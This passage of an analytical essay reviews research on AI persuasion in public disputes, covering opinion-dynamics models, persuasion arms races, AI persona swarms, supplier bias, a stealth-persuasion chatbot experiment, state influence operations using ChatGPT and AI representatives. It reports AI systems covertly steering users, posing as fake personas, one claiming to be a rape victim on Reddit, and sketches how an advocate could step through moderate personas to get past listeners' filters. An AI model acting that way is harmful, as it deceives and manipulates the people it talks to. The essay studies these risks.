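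Weatherall and colleagues found something similar when they simulated balanced journalism. From 1949 to 1987, the US Federal Communications Commission required broadcasters to cover controversial issues in a balanced way. In the simulation, a journalist reports one result for each side in every round. Policymakers still move towards the truth, because results favouring the better option are stronger on average. But they never get there faster than if the journalist picked two results at random. They also get there much more slowly than if they saw all the results, and that delay is often enough for an industry trying to put off regulation.

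All of these policymakers take the results at face value. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) models a more sceptical audience that allows for the advocate's motives. The advocate has several true facts and can share only one. The audience knows which way the advocate leans and how many facts the advocate had to choose from, so it can correct for the likely bias, and on average the advocate fails to mislead it.

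The audience still loses information. An advocate with many facts very probably has a nearly representative one, but it tends to send an extreme one, which is a less precise guide to the truth. Haghtalab and colleagues show that an audience can sometimes learn more from a poorly informed source that shares its preferences than from an expert who does not. In their model, people who trust their neighbours over a developer's consultant may be choosing sensibly.

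To make this correction, the audience also needs to know how many facts the advocate had to choose from. Suppose each fact differs from the truth by a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. The most favourable of ten facts overshoots the truth by about 1.5 units on average, and the most favourable of 1,000 by about 3.2. If the audience assumes that an AI advocate looked at ten facts when it looked at 1,000, it corrects for less than half of the bias. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) studies the harder case in which the audience does not know how much data the advocate holds.

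Distrusting all opponents also has drawbacks. In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) simulated scientists who share all their evidence honestly but give less weight to evidence from people with very different beliefs. The scientists could split into lasting camps, and their beliefs were typically less accurate as a result. People would do better to ask what an advocate on any side had reason to leave out.

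### How an even race dilutes the evidence

In the classic model of opinion dynamics, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions of those they listen to. If everyone starts with an independent guess and nobody is too influential, a large network ends up close to the truth.

Learning by averaging other people's opinions works only if everyone is willing to change their mind. Amir, Arieli and colleagues (2021) show in *Robust Naive Learning in Social Networks* that if a single bot in a DeGroot network, where participants repeatedly average their neighbors' opinions, never changes its opinion, everyone else eventually adopts it. Researchers call such a participant a stubborn agent. An AI advocate instructed to defend one position fits that description.

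*Multiagent Social Influence* (Tumu, Vasile and colleagues, 2025) extends the DeGroot model to any number of stubborn rivals, each with a limited budget of influence. In the model, people's starting opinions stop mattering in the long run. Opinion then depends only on what the rivals argue for, how much influence they exert on whom, and how people are connected.

Their model contains no evidence, but one can add it as another source that never changes. Let an audience's opinion, x, run from 0 (certain that a claim is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). One advocate always argues for 1, with weight a, and its opponent always argues for 0, with weight b. The evidence has weight e and truth value t, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If the audience gives its current opinion a weight of 1, its next opinion is:

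(x + a + e × t) ÷ (1 + a + b + e)

The opinion stops changing when this equals x, which happens at:

x = (a + e × t) ÷ (a + b + e)

The table shows where opinion settles on a true claim, using illustrative weights:

| Situation | Advocate for the claim (a) | Advocate against (b) | Evidence (e) | Final opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides campaign modestly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Only the side that is right escalates | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
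| Only the side that is wrong escalates | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Both escalate | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.52 |

Each side gains by escalating, whether or not the other does. This produces a persuasion arms race, in which each side raises its persuasive effort because the other does. Once both have escalated, the audience is almost undecided about a true claim. The advocates are as evenly matched as before and the evidence is as strong, but the evidence is now a much smaller share of what the audience hears. If the side that is right stopped, opinion would fall from 0.52 to 0.17.

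A fall in the price of persuasion can do more damage if the sides have unequal budgets. Suppose residents are making a true claim with a weight of 0.1 against a developer's 1, and the evidence again has a weight of 1. Opinion settles at 0.52. If persuasion then becomes ten times cheaper and both sides keep spending the same amount, their weights rise to 1 and 10, and opinion falls to 0.17. The developer's advantage over the residents is still ten to one, but the evidence now does little to offset it. As persuasion gets cheaper still, opinion approaches 0.09, the residents' share of total spending.

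The best reply is that cheap advocacy helps people who previously had almost none. Schneier and Sanders point out in Schneier on Security that most people lack the time to learn the specifics of a regulation, and that AI makes it easier for them to write a detailed comment. A developer's tenth submission also probably adds much less than its first. If neither side's weight can rise above 1, the same fall in price raises the residents' weight from 0.1 to 1 and leaves the developer's unchanged, so opinion rises from 0.52 to 0.67.

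Whether cheap persuasion helps the poorer side therefore depends on how quickly extra messages stop having an effect. A forum can limit the advantage of sending more messages by giving both sides equal space, but this can make the evidence look balanced when it favors one side, as in the example with ten studies each.

Tumu and colleagues' simulations offer some support for the idea that advantages fade as everyone does more. One player placed its influence carefully while two others placed theirs at random. As the players' budgets grew, the advantage of careful placement rose and then fell, because the random influence came to dominate. At a moderate budget, the best approach in networks of 100 people was still to concentrate most of the influence on the best-connected tenth. *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents* (2018) applies a similar method to real networks of tens of thousands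 of users and finds that targeting a small number of them can noticeably shift the opinions of the whole population. An advocate that can win over the administrator of a local Facebook group may not need to send many messages.

### How much the averaging models assume

These models largely assume the result that worries pessimists, because the audience in them never notices that the advocates would say the same things whatever the facts were. If it did notice, it would give both advocates zero weight, and its opinion would follow the evidence.

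The single bot's power over the whole network came from the assumption that people always move all the way to the average of their neighbours' opinions. Amir and colleagues also tried a rule under which people keep their previous opinion if it is within a set distance of that average, and otherwise move just far enough to bring it within that distance. Under this rule, in large networks that meet certain conditions on how people are connected, a bot influences only those near it, and nearly everyone else comes close to the truth.

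*Local non-Bayesian social learning with stubborn agents* (2019) models people who keep gathering evidence about the world while bots spread false opinions through their network. Whether people learn the truth depends on how many bots there are and how long the process lasts, and, as with tobacco, more time for discussion doesn't always help.

Another variation, called bounded confidence, assumes that people ignore opinions too far from their own. O'Connor and Weatherall describe the best-known version, by Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, in which people average only the opinions within a certain distance of their own. If that distance is small, the population splits into groups that no longer influence each other. An advocate for an extreme position would then fail to influence most people, however many messages it sent.

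An AI advocate could get around this by using several personas. Suppose someone with an opinion of 0.5 listens only to people whose opinions are within 0.2 of their own. They would ignore an advocate at 1 but listen to a persona at 0.65. After their opinion had moved a little, a persona at 0.75 could take over. A single campaigner would struggle to adjust how moderate they sound for every listener, but a language model can do this easily.

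Hegselmann and Krause later added a pull towards the truth and found that if everyone feels it even slightly, they all reach the truth eventually. This is compatible with the dilution result, because nobody who feels the pull is completely stubborn. The evidence still loses influence if well-funded advocates never update.

### When leaders can choose how divided the public is

In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) models leaders whose preferred policy may change, unlike the advocates discussed so far, who argue for a fixed position. In each period, a leader wants one of two policies and needs the support of half the public to carry it out. The leader can pay to change how many people support each policy, and larger changes cost disproportionately more.

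Suppose the right policy is worth 1 to the leader, and moving a share x of the public costs kx². A leader who considers only the current period will pay to move at most 1/√k of the public. If k is 25, for example, the limit is 0.2, so the leader can profitably move support for a policy to the halfway mark whenever it starts between 0.3 and 0.7. Outside that range, public opinion constrains the leader. If k falls to 4, a roughly sixfold fall in the cost of persuasion, the limit rises to 0.5 and the leader can get any policy through from any starting point.

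A leader who plans ahead has a reason to keep the public divided. If half the public supports each policy, the leader can switch between them at almost no cost when circumstances change. Kunievsky proves that a single leader never moves opinion away from an even split, and moves it towards one faster as persuasion gets cheaper. He calls this polarisation, meaning only that opinion is evenly divided, not that the two halves dislike each other.

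Kunievsky then adds a rival who always wants the opposite policy and takes turns in power with the first leader. An even split is now risky because the rival can turn it into a majority just as easily. The leader may instead prefer what Kunievsky calls a "semi-lock", which means building so much support for a policy that overturning it isn't worthwhile for the rival.

For example, suppose k is 25 and 60% of the public supports the policy the leader wants now. The leader has an 80% chance of wanting the same policy next period and values next period's benefits at 90% of today's. If the leader does nothing, the rival will get its way next period, so the leader's total benefit is 1. Raising support to 70% costs 0.25 but prevents the rival from overturning the policy. This adds an expected 0.72 next period, for a total of 1.47. If k is 4, locking in the policy requires unanimous support, which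 costs 0.64 and reduces the total to 1.08. If k is below 4, the leader cannot lock in the policy.

In Kunievsky's simulations over many periods, competition can protect a broad consensus while persuasion is fairly expensive, because rivals often leave it alone. That consensus need not be correct, since the leader chose it for being hard to overturn. When persuasion is cheap, neither rival can deter the other, and opinion converges on an even split.

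Kunievsky deliberately leaves open how leaders change people's minds, and some leaders may have good intentions. For example, a leader might be waiting for the public to catch up with new information about a policy that would benefit everyone. But the model leaves out citizens who weigh reasons or resent being manipulated. It also lets only the leader in power influence opinion, so the two sides never argue at the same time. It therefore fits successive governments better than a planning dispute in which both sides have AI advocates. The model also assumes that persuasion costs fall, so it cannot be used to measure how far AI has reduced them.

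### Crowds that are not there

An advocate can also gain influence by appearing to be many people. People have done this for years through computational propaganda, the use of automated or coordinated accounts to influence public opinion. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026) that language models could make such propaganda much more effective.

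They describe swarms of thousands of AI personas that one operator controls. Each persona has its own history and writing style, and joins in conversations instead of repeating a script. The swarm can map who talks to whom, enter a community, test different messages on its members and spread the ones that work. It can keep this up for months. Older detection methods look for accounts that behave suspiciously alike, so a swarm whose members post at different times and in different styles is harder to find.

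People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, and Schroeder and colleagues expect AI swarms to exploit this by creating a false consensus. They also worry about the loss of independent voices. When people judge independently, their mistakes tend to cancel out, so the average of their judgements is often more accurate than any one of them. A council that hears from 200 residents independently reporting a humming noise at night has good evidence of a hum, but if one operator runs all 200 accounts, the council may count what is at most one report as 200.

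Exposing fake accounts does not undo all the harm. Schroeder and colleagues point out that people will start to mistake genuine users for bots, and some may leave public forums. In Llanrumney, one of the data centre's few visible supporters looked like an AI sock puppet, so a resident who welcomed the jobs might now struggle to convince others that they are a real person.

A second swarm on the other side would not solve the problem, because the audience would then see two false crowds. Schroeder and colleagues support using AI agents to counter manipulation, but want them clearly labeled, supervised by humans and used only where someone has detected a swarm. Defenders who posted indiscriminately could drown out the people they were trying to protect.

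The evidence that swarms would change many minds is much weaker than the description of what they can do. UBC's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026), a university announcement of the *Science* paper, describes swarms that can "tilt elections". Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that field experiments have found at most modest changes in attitudes. Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter reached few people, with 1% of users seeing 70% of its content, and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that reliance on human labour and crude messages held the operation back, and that AI removes those limits. That is plausible, but the operation may also have failed because most people weren't interested.

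Opinions can lose their independence without any deception. The objector whose chatbot suggested flood risk was a real person with real concerns. If that chatbot gave the same suggestions to 50 neighbours, the council would receive 50 sincere objections that agreed partly because one model had helped write them.

### Who controls the advocates

The two sides in a dispute might also have AI advocates of very different quality. A wealthy campaign might pay for a better model, more computing time and staff to test its messages, while its opponents use a free chatbot. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems changed people's attitudes more than elite competitive debaters did, largely because the systems could supply more information more quickly. They warn that campaigns with the most capable AI could beat rivals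 who have a stronger case or more talented human advocates.

The gap in model quality may matter less than it seems, at least for errors that an official can check. A residents' group doesn't need the best model to find an error in a transport statement, and a correct objection is still correct if the developer's reply is more fluent. But when the outcome depends on persuading thousands of voters in private conversations, a small difference in quality could add up.

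Giving everyone the same model would remove this inequality but leave the supplier in control of what the model will argue. The supplier decides which requests the model refuses, which considerations it tends to raise and how much effort it puts into each side. Some of this control is desirable, such as making the model refuse to invent case law. But a supplier could use the same methods to stop its model from arguing for a lawful but unwelcome position, or to make it argue less well.

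The tilt can be unintentional, because language models have tendencies of their own. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026), which simulates two rival campaign agents with equal budgets, treats these tendencies as one factor in which agent wins.

The dilution formula shows why even a slight tilt could matter. Suppose both advocates have a weight of 10, the evidence has a weight of 1 and the claim is true. Opinion settles at 0.52. If the supplier's model is 10% less effective when it argues for the claim, that side's weight falls to 9 and opinion settles at exactly 0.5, which cancels out the effect of the evidence. With modest campaigns, where all three weights start at 1, the same handicap only lowers opinion from 0.67 to 0.66. The supplier's power relative to the evidence therefore grows as both sides rely more on AI advocates.

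AI suppliers sometimes have a direct interest in the outcome. The companies that build the leading models need data centres, so a resident who uses a chatbot to oppose one is relying on a product of the industry that wants it built. This conflict of interest does not prove bias, and the chatbots in the English planning cases seem to have helped objectors readily enough. But an objector would struggle to tell whether a model had left out the best argument against the data centre.

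Competition between suppliers provides some protection. A campaign that gets a refusal can try another company's model or run one on its own computers, and a supplier with a reputation for sabotaging its customers' arguments would lose business. This works best for refusals, because customers can see them. Someone would have to test a model on many matched arguments for both sides to detect a 10% handicap. The audience is in a worse position, because it can't notice the absence of an argument it has never heard. Schneier and Sanders favour antitrust law and public alternatives to corporate AI, which could give campaigners more choice of supplier, though a public model would also need rules about what it may refuse to argue.

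## The case that automated persuasion changes little outside experiments

A supplier that weakened one side's arguments would gain little if hardly anyone was listening to either side. Sceptics make much the same reply to the rest of the pessimists' case. The subtitle of Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) sums up their view: "AIs can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen". Most sceptics accept that AI systems persuade people well in experiments, where researchers pay participants to hold a conversation, but they doubt that campaigns can get people to hold such conversations in ordinary life.

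### Attention, reach and loyalty

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that being persuasive is easier than winning people's attention or changing a view they already hold.

In the Wisconsin texting campaign, for example, the chatbot texted 1.1 million people and about 10,000 replied. If it had changed the votes of one in five of those who replied, which is a generous guess, it would have gained about 2,000 votes, or 0.2% of the number of people it texted. Doubling either the chatbot's persuasiveness or the number of replies would have gained another 2,000.

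The cost of reaching people also limits how much AI can cut the price of persuasion. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saves roughly a quarter to a half, but the pessimists' more alarming calculations assume persuasion becomes many times cheaper.

Political scientists had found campaigns surprisingly ineffective well before chatbots. *Don't panic yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviews much of this work. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on American general elections and found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. In a separate experiment, a campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 adverts each over eight months, with very small effects on turnout.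 Researchers also removed political adverts from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, and found no detectable difference in turnout or in what people thought of the candidates.

Most of this research concerns adverts, which cannot answer a voter's question, so its findings may not apply to conversations. Tadepalli looks for more recent evidence in the 2026 midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, about 90% of it by Republicans. He argues that if the adverts had worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because many other things affect elections and polling errors, and Republicans might have done even worse without the adverts. It also concerns adverts that people made with AI tools, which are very different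 from agents that argue.

Sceptics also point out that people rarely come to a campaign undecided. Simon and Altay describe party loyalty, which people often form early in life, as a filter on whatever they hear later. The averaging models behind the dilution argument leave out these loyalties. Suppose an audience's existing loyalties have a fixed weight of 50 and lead it to give a true claim a probability of 0.3. The evidence has a weight of 1, and each advocate's weight can be anything from 1 to 10. The audience's final probability then falls between 0.27 and 0.42, compared with a range of 0.17 to 0.92 without the loyalties.

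An arms race poses little risk to an audience like this, but the audience also learns very little. Without any advocates, the evidence would raise its opinion only from 0.30 to 0.31. Simon and Altay report a similar pattern in research on news, where people are good at spotting false stories but tend to be too sceptical of true ones.

Mass persuasion sometimes works quickly. When Queen Elizabeth II died in 2022, people believed the news almost at once because they trusted the sources and the sources agreed. Two AI advocates instructed to disagree cannot provide such agreement, and people have little reason to trust either.

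### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Sceptics consider getting people to talk to an AI the hardest step in persuading them, but experiments usually skip it by using participants who have already agreed to talk. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) included that step in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, which examined what would happen if a supplier secretly told its chatbot to promote a political view. A crude example had occurred in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects.

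The researchers built a chatbot service with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first used it for four weeks to get used to it and come to trust it. On 4 August 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for the next eight weeks.

In the hidden-persuasion arm, the chatbot had instructions to argue against each person's existing view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally and at most once in any relevant conversation. The control arm used the ordinary chatbot throughout. The third arm also used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, but during the final survey its members had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI. The other two arms had a survey conversation about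 autumn instead.

Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income as the topic to give hidden persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm opinions on it, and it is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs, money and AI. The researchers also paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

Even so, after five weeks the chatbot had managed to raise UBI with only a third of the people in the hidden-persuasion arm. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, the chatbot had raised UBI with 60% of the group, and the topic had come up in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

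The hidden campaign moved people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) in the direction the chatbot argued. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
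| Shift in support for or against $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words about UBI per conversation | 54 | 212 |
| Increase in ratings of the chatbot as "trying to persuade", in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The hidden effect is barely distinguishable from zero. On the $1,500 question, which the researchers treated as an imaginary ballot measure, the effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 points in the intended one. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment showed no detectable effect and no sign that one was building up.

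The lack of openings explains only part of the gap. When Velez and colleagues adjusted for the many people who never received an argument, the estimated effect on those who did was 0.068, about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. The two models behind the service, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, were able to persuade people about UBI. In a separate survey experiment, each shifted attitudes by more than half a standard deviation in one conversation.

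Timing probably explains some of the remaining difference. People gave their views straight after the open conversation, but they might have seen a hidden argument weeks before the final survey. Among people whose chatbot had a chance to raise UBI in the 24 hours before that survey, the estimated effect of receiving an argument was 0.14, or two-fifths of the effect of an open conversation. Velez and colleagues caution that this comparison is not a reliable causal estimate, because it depends on what people chose to talk about. A passing remark is also much weaker persuasion than a conversation devoted to the subject.

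The hidden campaign had a drawback for the chatbot's imaginary supplier. People in that arm were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they used it no less during the experiment and trusted it about as much as other participants did.

### What a one-sided experiment can settle

The experiment is good evidence that a supplier could not shift public opinion substantially by adding a discreet instruction to a popular chatbot. But the instruction was deliberately restrained, and Velez and colleagues did not train a model specifically to persuade or give it slanted sources, either of which might have had a larger effect. They expect hidden persuasion to have even less effect, however, on issues where people have firm party loyalties.

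The experiment is much weaker evidence about disputes in which every side has an AI advocate. Each participant heard from one advocate, which always argued against that person's view, and nobody argued back. A second hidden advocate might have cancelled out the first, or the conflict between them might have made people notice the subject and think about it. The experiment also could not show whether competition makes people more accurate, because no fact determines whether a country ought to have a basic income.

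One result does suggest that hidden advocates would compete on unequal terms, even if they used the same model and similar instructions. People whose chatbot argued for UBI had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for those whose chatbot argued against it. Velez and colleagues found that the case for UBI was easier to work into ordinary conversation. Someone worried about losing a job gives a chatbot an obvious reason to mention a guaranteed income, but a chatbot opposing the policy has to introduce it first. The opposing chatbots also tended to begin by acknowledging the policy's benefits. In a planning dispute, someone worried about noise might similarly give the objectors' advocate more openings than the developer's.

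The sceptics' argument about attention also applies better to voters than to officials, because a person chatting about holiday plans can ignore a remark about UBI, while a planning officer has to read the objections.

### What propaganda campaigns have achieved

Governments were paying people to influence online discussion long before language models, and some chose not to argue at all. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) analysed leaked emails from a district propaganda office in Jiangxi province. The emails contained more than 43,000 posts that government commenters wrote while posing as ordinary citizens. Extrapolating to the whole country, King and colleagues estimated that the government produced about 448 million such posts a year.

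Most of these commenters' posts praised China or celebrated its revolutionary history, and they tended to appear in coordinated bursts. Almost none defended the government against its critics, although journalists and academics had assumed that the commenters did this. King and colleagues concluded that the aim was to draw attention away from subjects that might lead to protests.

This partly supports the sceptics, since a government with an enormous supply of commenters apparently saw little point in using them to win arguments. But it also means studies of persuasion could miss the purpose of such campaigns. A campaign could keep a subject out of public discussion without changing anyone's mind about it, and AI agents could produce distracting posts very cheaply. The leaked posts reveal the government's tactics, but they don't show that the distraction worked.

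Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter aimed to influence voters, but Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) found that it reached few people and had no measurable effect on attitudes, polarisation or voting. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, they linked surveys of 1,496 American users with the posts in their feeds. In the last month of the election campaign, an average feed contained about four posts a day from Russian accounts, 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media. Most people received no posts from Russian accounts in a given week, so the average overstates typical exposure.

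Strong Republicans received roughly nine times as many posts from the Russian accounts as Democrats or independents did, so the posts mostly reached people who already supported the candidate the accounts favored. The study was not an experiment and covered only one platform, so it cannot rule out a small effect. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* cites a working paper that found significant changes in how people tweeted after Russian bots contacted them, but that evidence is only correlational.

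The first campaigns to use ChatGPT did no better. In OpenAI's first report on them, none of five operations rated higher than 2 on a six-point scale of how far their material had spread beyond their own accounts. Tadepalli uses these ratings as evidence that AI propaganda does not work. But by the time he wrote, in November 2026, OpenAI had rated a Russian operation at 5 and an Iranian one at 4 (Johnson 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*).

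The Russian operators worked through a supposed Latin American think tank, the Social Research Center, with a fictitious leader named Mia Clark. They tried to damage Ukraine's reputation and intervened in domestic politics. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, they released a fake recording in which a water company employee said the government was about to cut off the supply to La Paz. The government had to deny this.

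The Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen publications. One of the publications had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

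Both operations got attention by using other people's audiences and credibility. The Russian think tank employed researchers in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for, and these researchers wrote most of its material. Huo (2026) noted in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that ChatGPT helped with other tasks, including fake documents, scripts for recordings and reports to the operators' bosses. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* is the original account, and Antoniuk quotes the company's view that the campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". The campaigns are therefore better evidence that propaganda can still find an audience than that AI has changed how it does so.

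The ratings measure spread and official reactions, so a rating of 5 does not mean that anybody changed their mind. A campaign can also fail even when it exploits a serious local grievance. OpenAI described an operation of Chinese origin that tried to exploit Americans' worries about data centres and energy prices, but found no evidence that it had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts.

### AI agencies with $100 a week

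Campaigns can also pay for attention, and AI systems can now decide how to spend the money. In *Building a fully automated political ads agency* (2026), Bohrnsen describes a four-week trial by Free Systems, a newsletter on AI and politics. Four AI-run agencies, based on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot, each received $100 a week to advertise the newsletter on Instagram.

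Each agency had several AI agents with different jobs. A "boss" read the newsletter's archive, commissioned adverts and divided the budget. An "art director" checked drafts against the original articles, an "artist" produced the images, and a "critic" asked for revisions. After the adverts ran, an "analyst" studied the results and the agency repeated the process.

By the fourth week, the agencies were attracting nearly three times as many subscribers as in the first, at less than half the cost per subscriber. In total, they produced 79 adverts, drew more than 27,000 views and won just over 100 subscribers. Meta barred eight of the adverts for breaking its rules. Free Systems dropped the Moonshot agency after two weeks because of its poor results. Dropping it would have lowered the average cost per subscriber even if the other agencies had not improved.

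The agencies were still expensive. If they spent their full budgets, about $1,400 in all, each new subscriber cost nearly $14, and Free Systems had told them that a subscriber was worth about $1. The 79 adverts cost only about $11 to make, or 14 cents each, so almost all the money must have gone on getting people to see them.

That fits the sceptics' view that AI reduces the cost of producing messages but not the cost of getting people's attention. Meta sells advertising space by auction, so if both sides of a dispute used agencies like these, they could bid against each other for the same audience and pay more to reach it.

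But the trial was small, had no human agency for comparison, and asked people to subscribe to a newsletter, which is a different task from persuading them to change their vote. The trial did show that AI agents can make, place and revise political adverts on a budget a residents' group could afford.

### Close contests, officials and trust

Even by the sceptics' own figures, AI advocates could matter. Two thousand votes would not have changed the result in Wisconsin, but they would decide many local races. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election. If rival campaigns gain similar numbers of votes, the effects may cancel out, but neither can safely stop. An arms race therefore only requires each side to think that a few votes are worth the money, and voters may get many more messages even if almost nobody changes their mind.

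Mass campaigns can also create work for officials without persuading the public. Somebody in the Bolivian government had to deal with the fake recording, just as English planning officers have to deal with hundreds of AI-written emails. A false claim could also mislead the officials themselves. A planning committee has only a few members, so a well-made but misleading report could change its decision even if they are harder to persuade than survey participants.

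AI can also do harm without persuading anyone. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* warns of last-minute AI fakes that could deter people from voting. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, is more worried that people may lose confidence in elections, governments and the news because they believe politicians are using AI to interfere, even if hardly any are. The Atlantic Council (2024) describes an early case, a viral claim that photographs of a real crowd at a Kamala Harris event were fakes. Public figures can exploit such doubts by dismissing genuine evidence against them as AI-generated, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend.

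Suspicion of this kind can fall on the wrong people even when no AI is involved. King and colleagues sampled posts by Chinese users whom others had accused of being government commenters. About 65% of the posts either made arguments or taunted foreign countries, which the real commenters almost never did. The few accused people the researchers could identify included a comedian and a marketing executive.

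The argument from scarce attention is weakest when people seek out the conversation. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, broadly agrees with the sceptics about current real-world effects but mentions an exception. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people post their opinions and invite others to change them. The accounts did better than about 98% of human users. They also lied about who they were, and one claimed to be a rape victim. The forum gave the accounts an audience that wanted to hear opposing arguments, which campaigns usually have to pay for.

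Few conversations with chatbots are about elections. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, when elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude and requests for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%. Politics, policy and social issues together accounted for about 5.75%. People who raise politics with a chatbot are probably more interested in it than most, and so harder to persuade. But if more people come to rely on chatbots for political information, the companies that supply them will have an audience without having to interrupt anyone.

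Evidence of an effect may be missing partly because these methods are so new. Simon and Altay base their conclusions about AI mainly on the elections of 2024, when campaigns had barely begun to use conversational agents, and the technique was still spreading in 2026. Linch adds that academic studies lag behind the newest models and may not bring out everything they can do. Slow adoption would explain why researchers have seen so little effect so far, but it is no reason to expect people to start replying to political texts.

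## Whether citizens can deliberate through AI representatives

People who ignore political texts mostly stay away from planning meetings too. Their inattention protects them from persuasion, but it also leaves public decisions to the few who turn up. Some researchers therefore want AI agents to attend for the absent and say what they would have said.

### Taking part without being there

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) cite several proposals for AI representatives that predate the technology in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. One is César Hidalgo's "augmented democracy" of 2019, which would give each citizen a digital twin to take part in politics for them. Anthis and colleagues argue that agents could contribute to far more discussions than the people they represent have time for, including technical ones that those people would need training to join. Agents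 could also work with confidential information that companies and governments can't share with the public. A resident's agent might read a developer's contract with the grid operator and press for conditions without revealing the terms, but the resident could not then check the agent's reasons.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes a different argument for delegation in *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (2021). He separates deliberation, in which people work out what they want and settle their disagreements, from competition, which includes making money, running campaigns and fighting wars. Competition pushes people towards views that help them win. Christiano fears that AI will speed up competition so much that it determines what people value.

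Two rivals could agree to stop competing until they had thought things through, but such a truce is hard to arrange. Christiano suggests that each of them instead let an AI compete for them while they deliberate at their own pace. Once they know what they want, they can tell their AIs how to use the influence the AIs have gained. This requires AIs that reliably do what their principals want and can shield them from the competition. Christiano has humanity's long-term future in mind, but a planning dispute could work in a similar way. Agents for the residents and the developer could handle the deadlines and lobbying while the townspeople took their time deciding what they wanted from the site.

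Persuasion is the main difficulty. Suppose two citizens, Alice and Bob, each have an AI representative. They have to talk to learn from each other, but each conversation is also a chance to manipulate. An AI that faithfully does what Alice wants cannot protect her if Bob changes what she wants, because he can persuade her to give it different instructions. If she asks it to screen his messages, it has to decide which of his arguments are manipulative, and so begins to shape her views itself.

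Christiano acknowledges the problem and has no clean solution. People could deliberate separately for a long time, but then they wouldn't learn from each other. They could also agree to rule out some kinds of manipulation, if they could define them. An AI in a fast-moving contest will also face choices its principal has never considered. To instruct it, the principal would have to think about the contest they had tried to leave behind.

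Wei Dai, who commented on the proposal, doubted that people deliberate well without competition. He argued that good habits of reasoning spread largely because the societies that adopted them won wars or grew richer, so these habits might decay without that pressure. Neither he nor Christiano had much evidence, but Dai guessed that bad deliberation would reduce the future's potential value by more than half, while Christiano guessed a loss of about 10% from avoidable failures and another 10% from harder ones.

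Christiano wants AI to handle competition so that people can deliberate, whereas AI-delegated deliberation hands the deliberation itself to agents.

### What a proxy leaves out

The philosophers Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*, ask what would be wrong with using AI representatives that worked well. They conclude that "on first principles it seems a bad idea", though they accept that such agents might reflect people's preferences more faithfully than politicians do, and they think the experiment is worth running.

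Much of their case concerns how people's views change. An agent that relies on an initial survey or interview argues for what its principal thought at the time. Designers could partly fix this by having the agent consult its principal again during the discussion. But Lazar and Manuali also value the experience of dealing directly with people who disagree, seeing their side and changing one's mind as a result. A resident who opposes the data centre might think differently after hearing an unemployed neighbour explain what a job there would mean. If the neighbour explains it to the resident's agent instead, the resident gets a summary at best.

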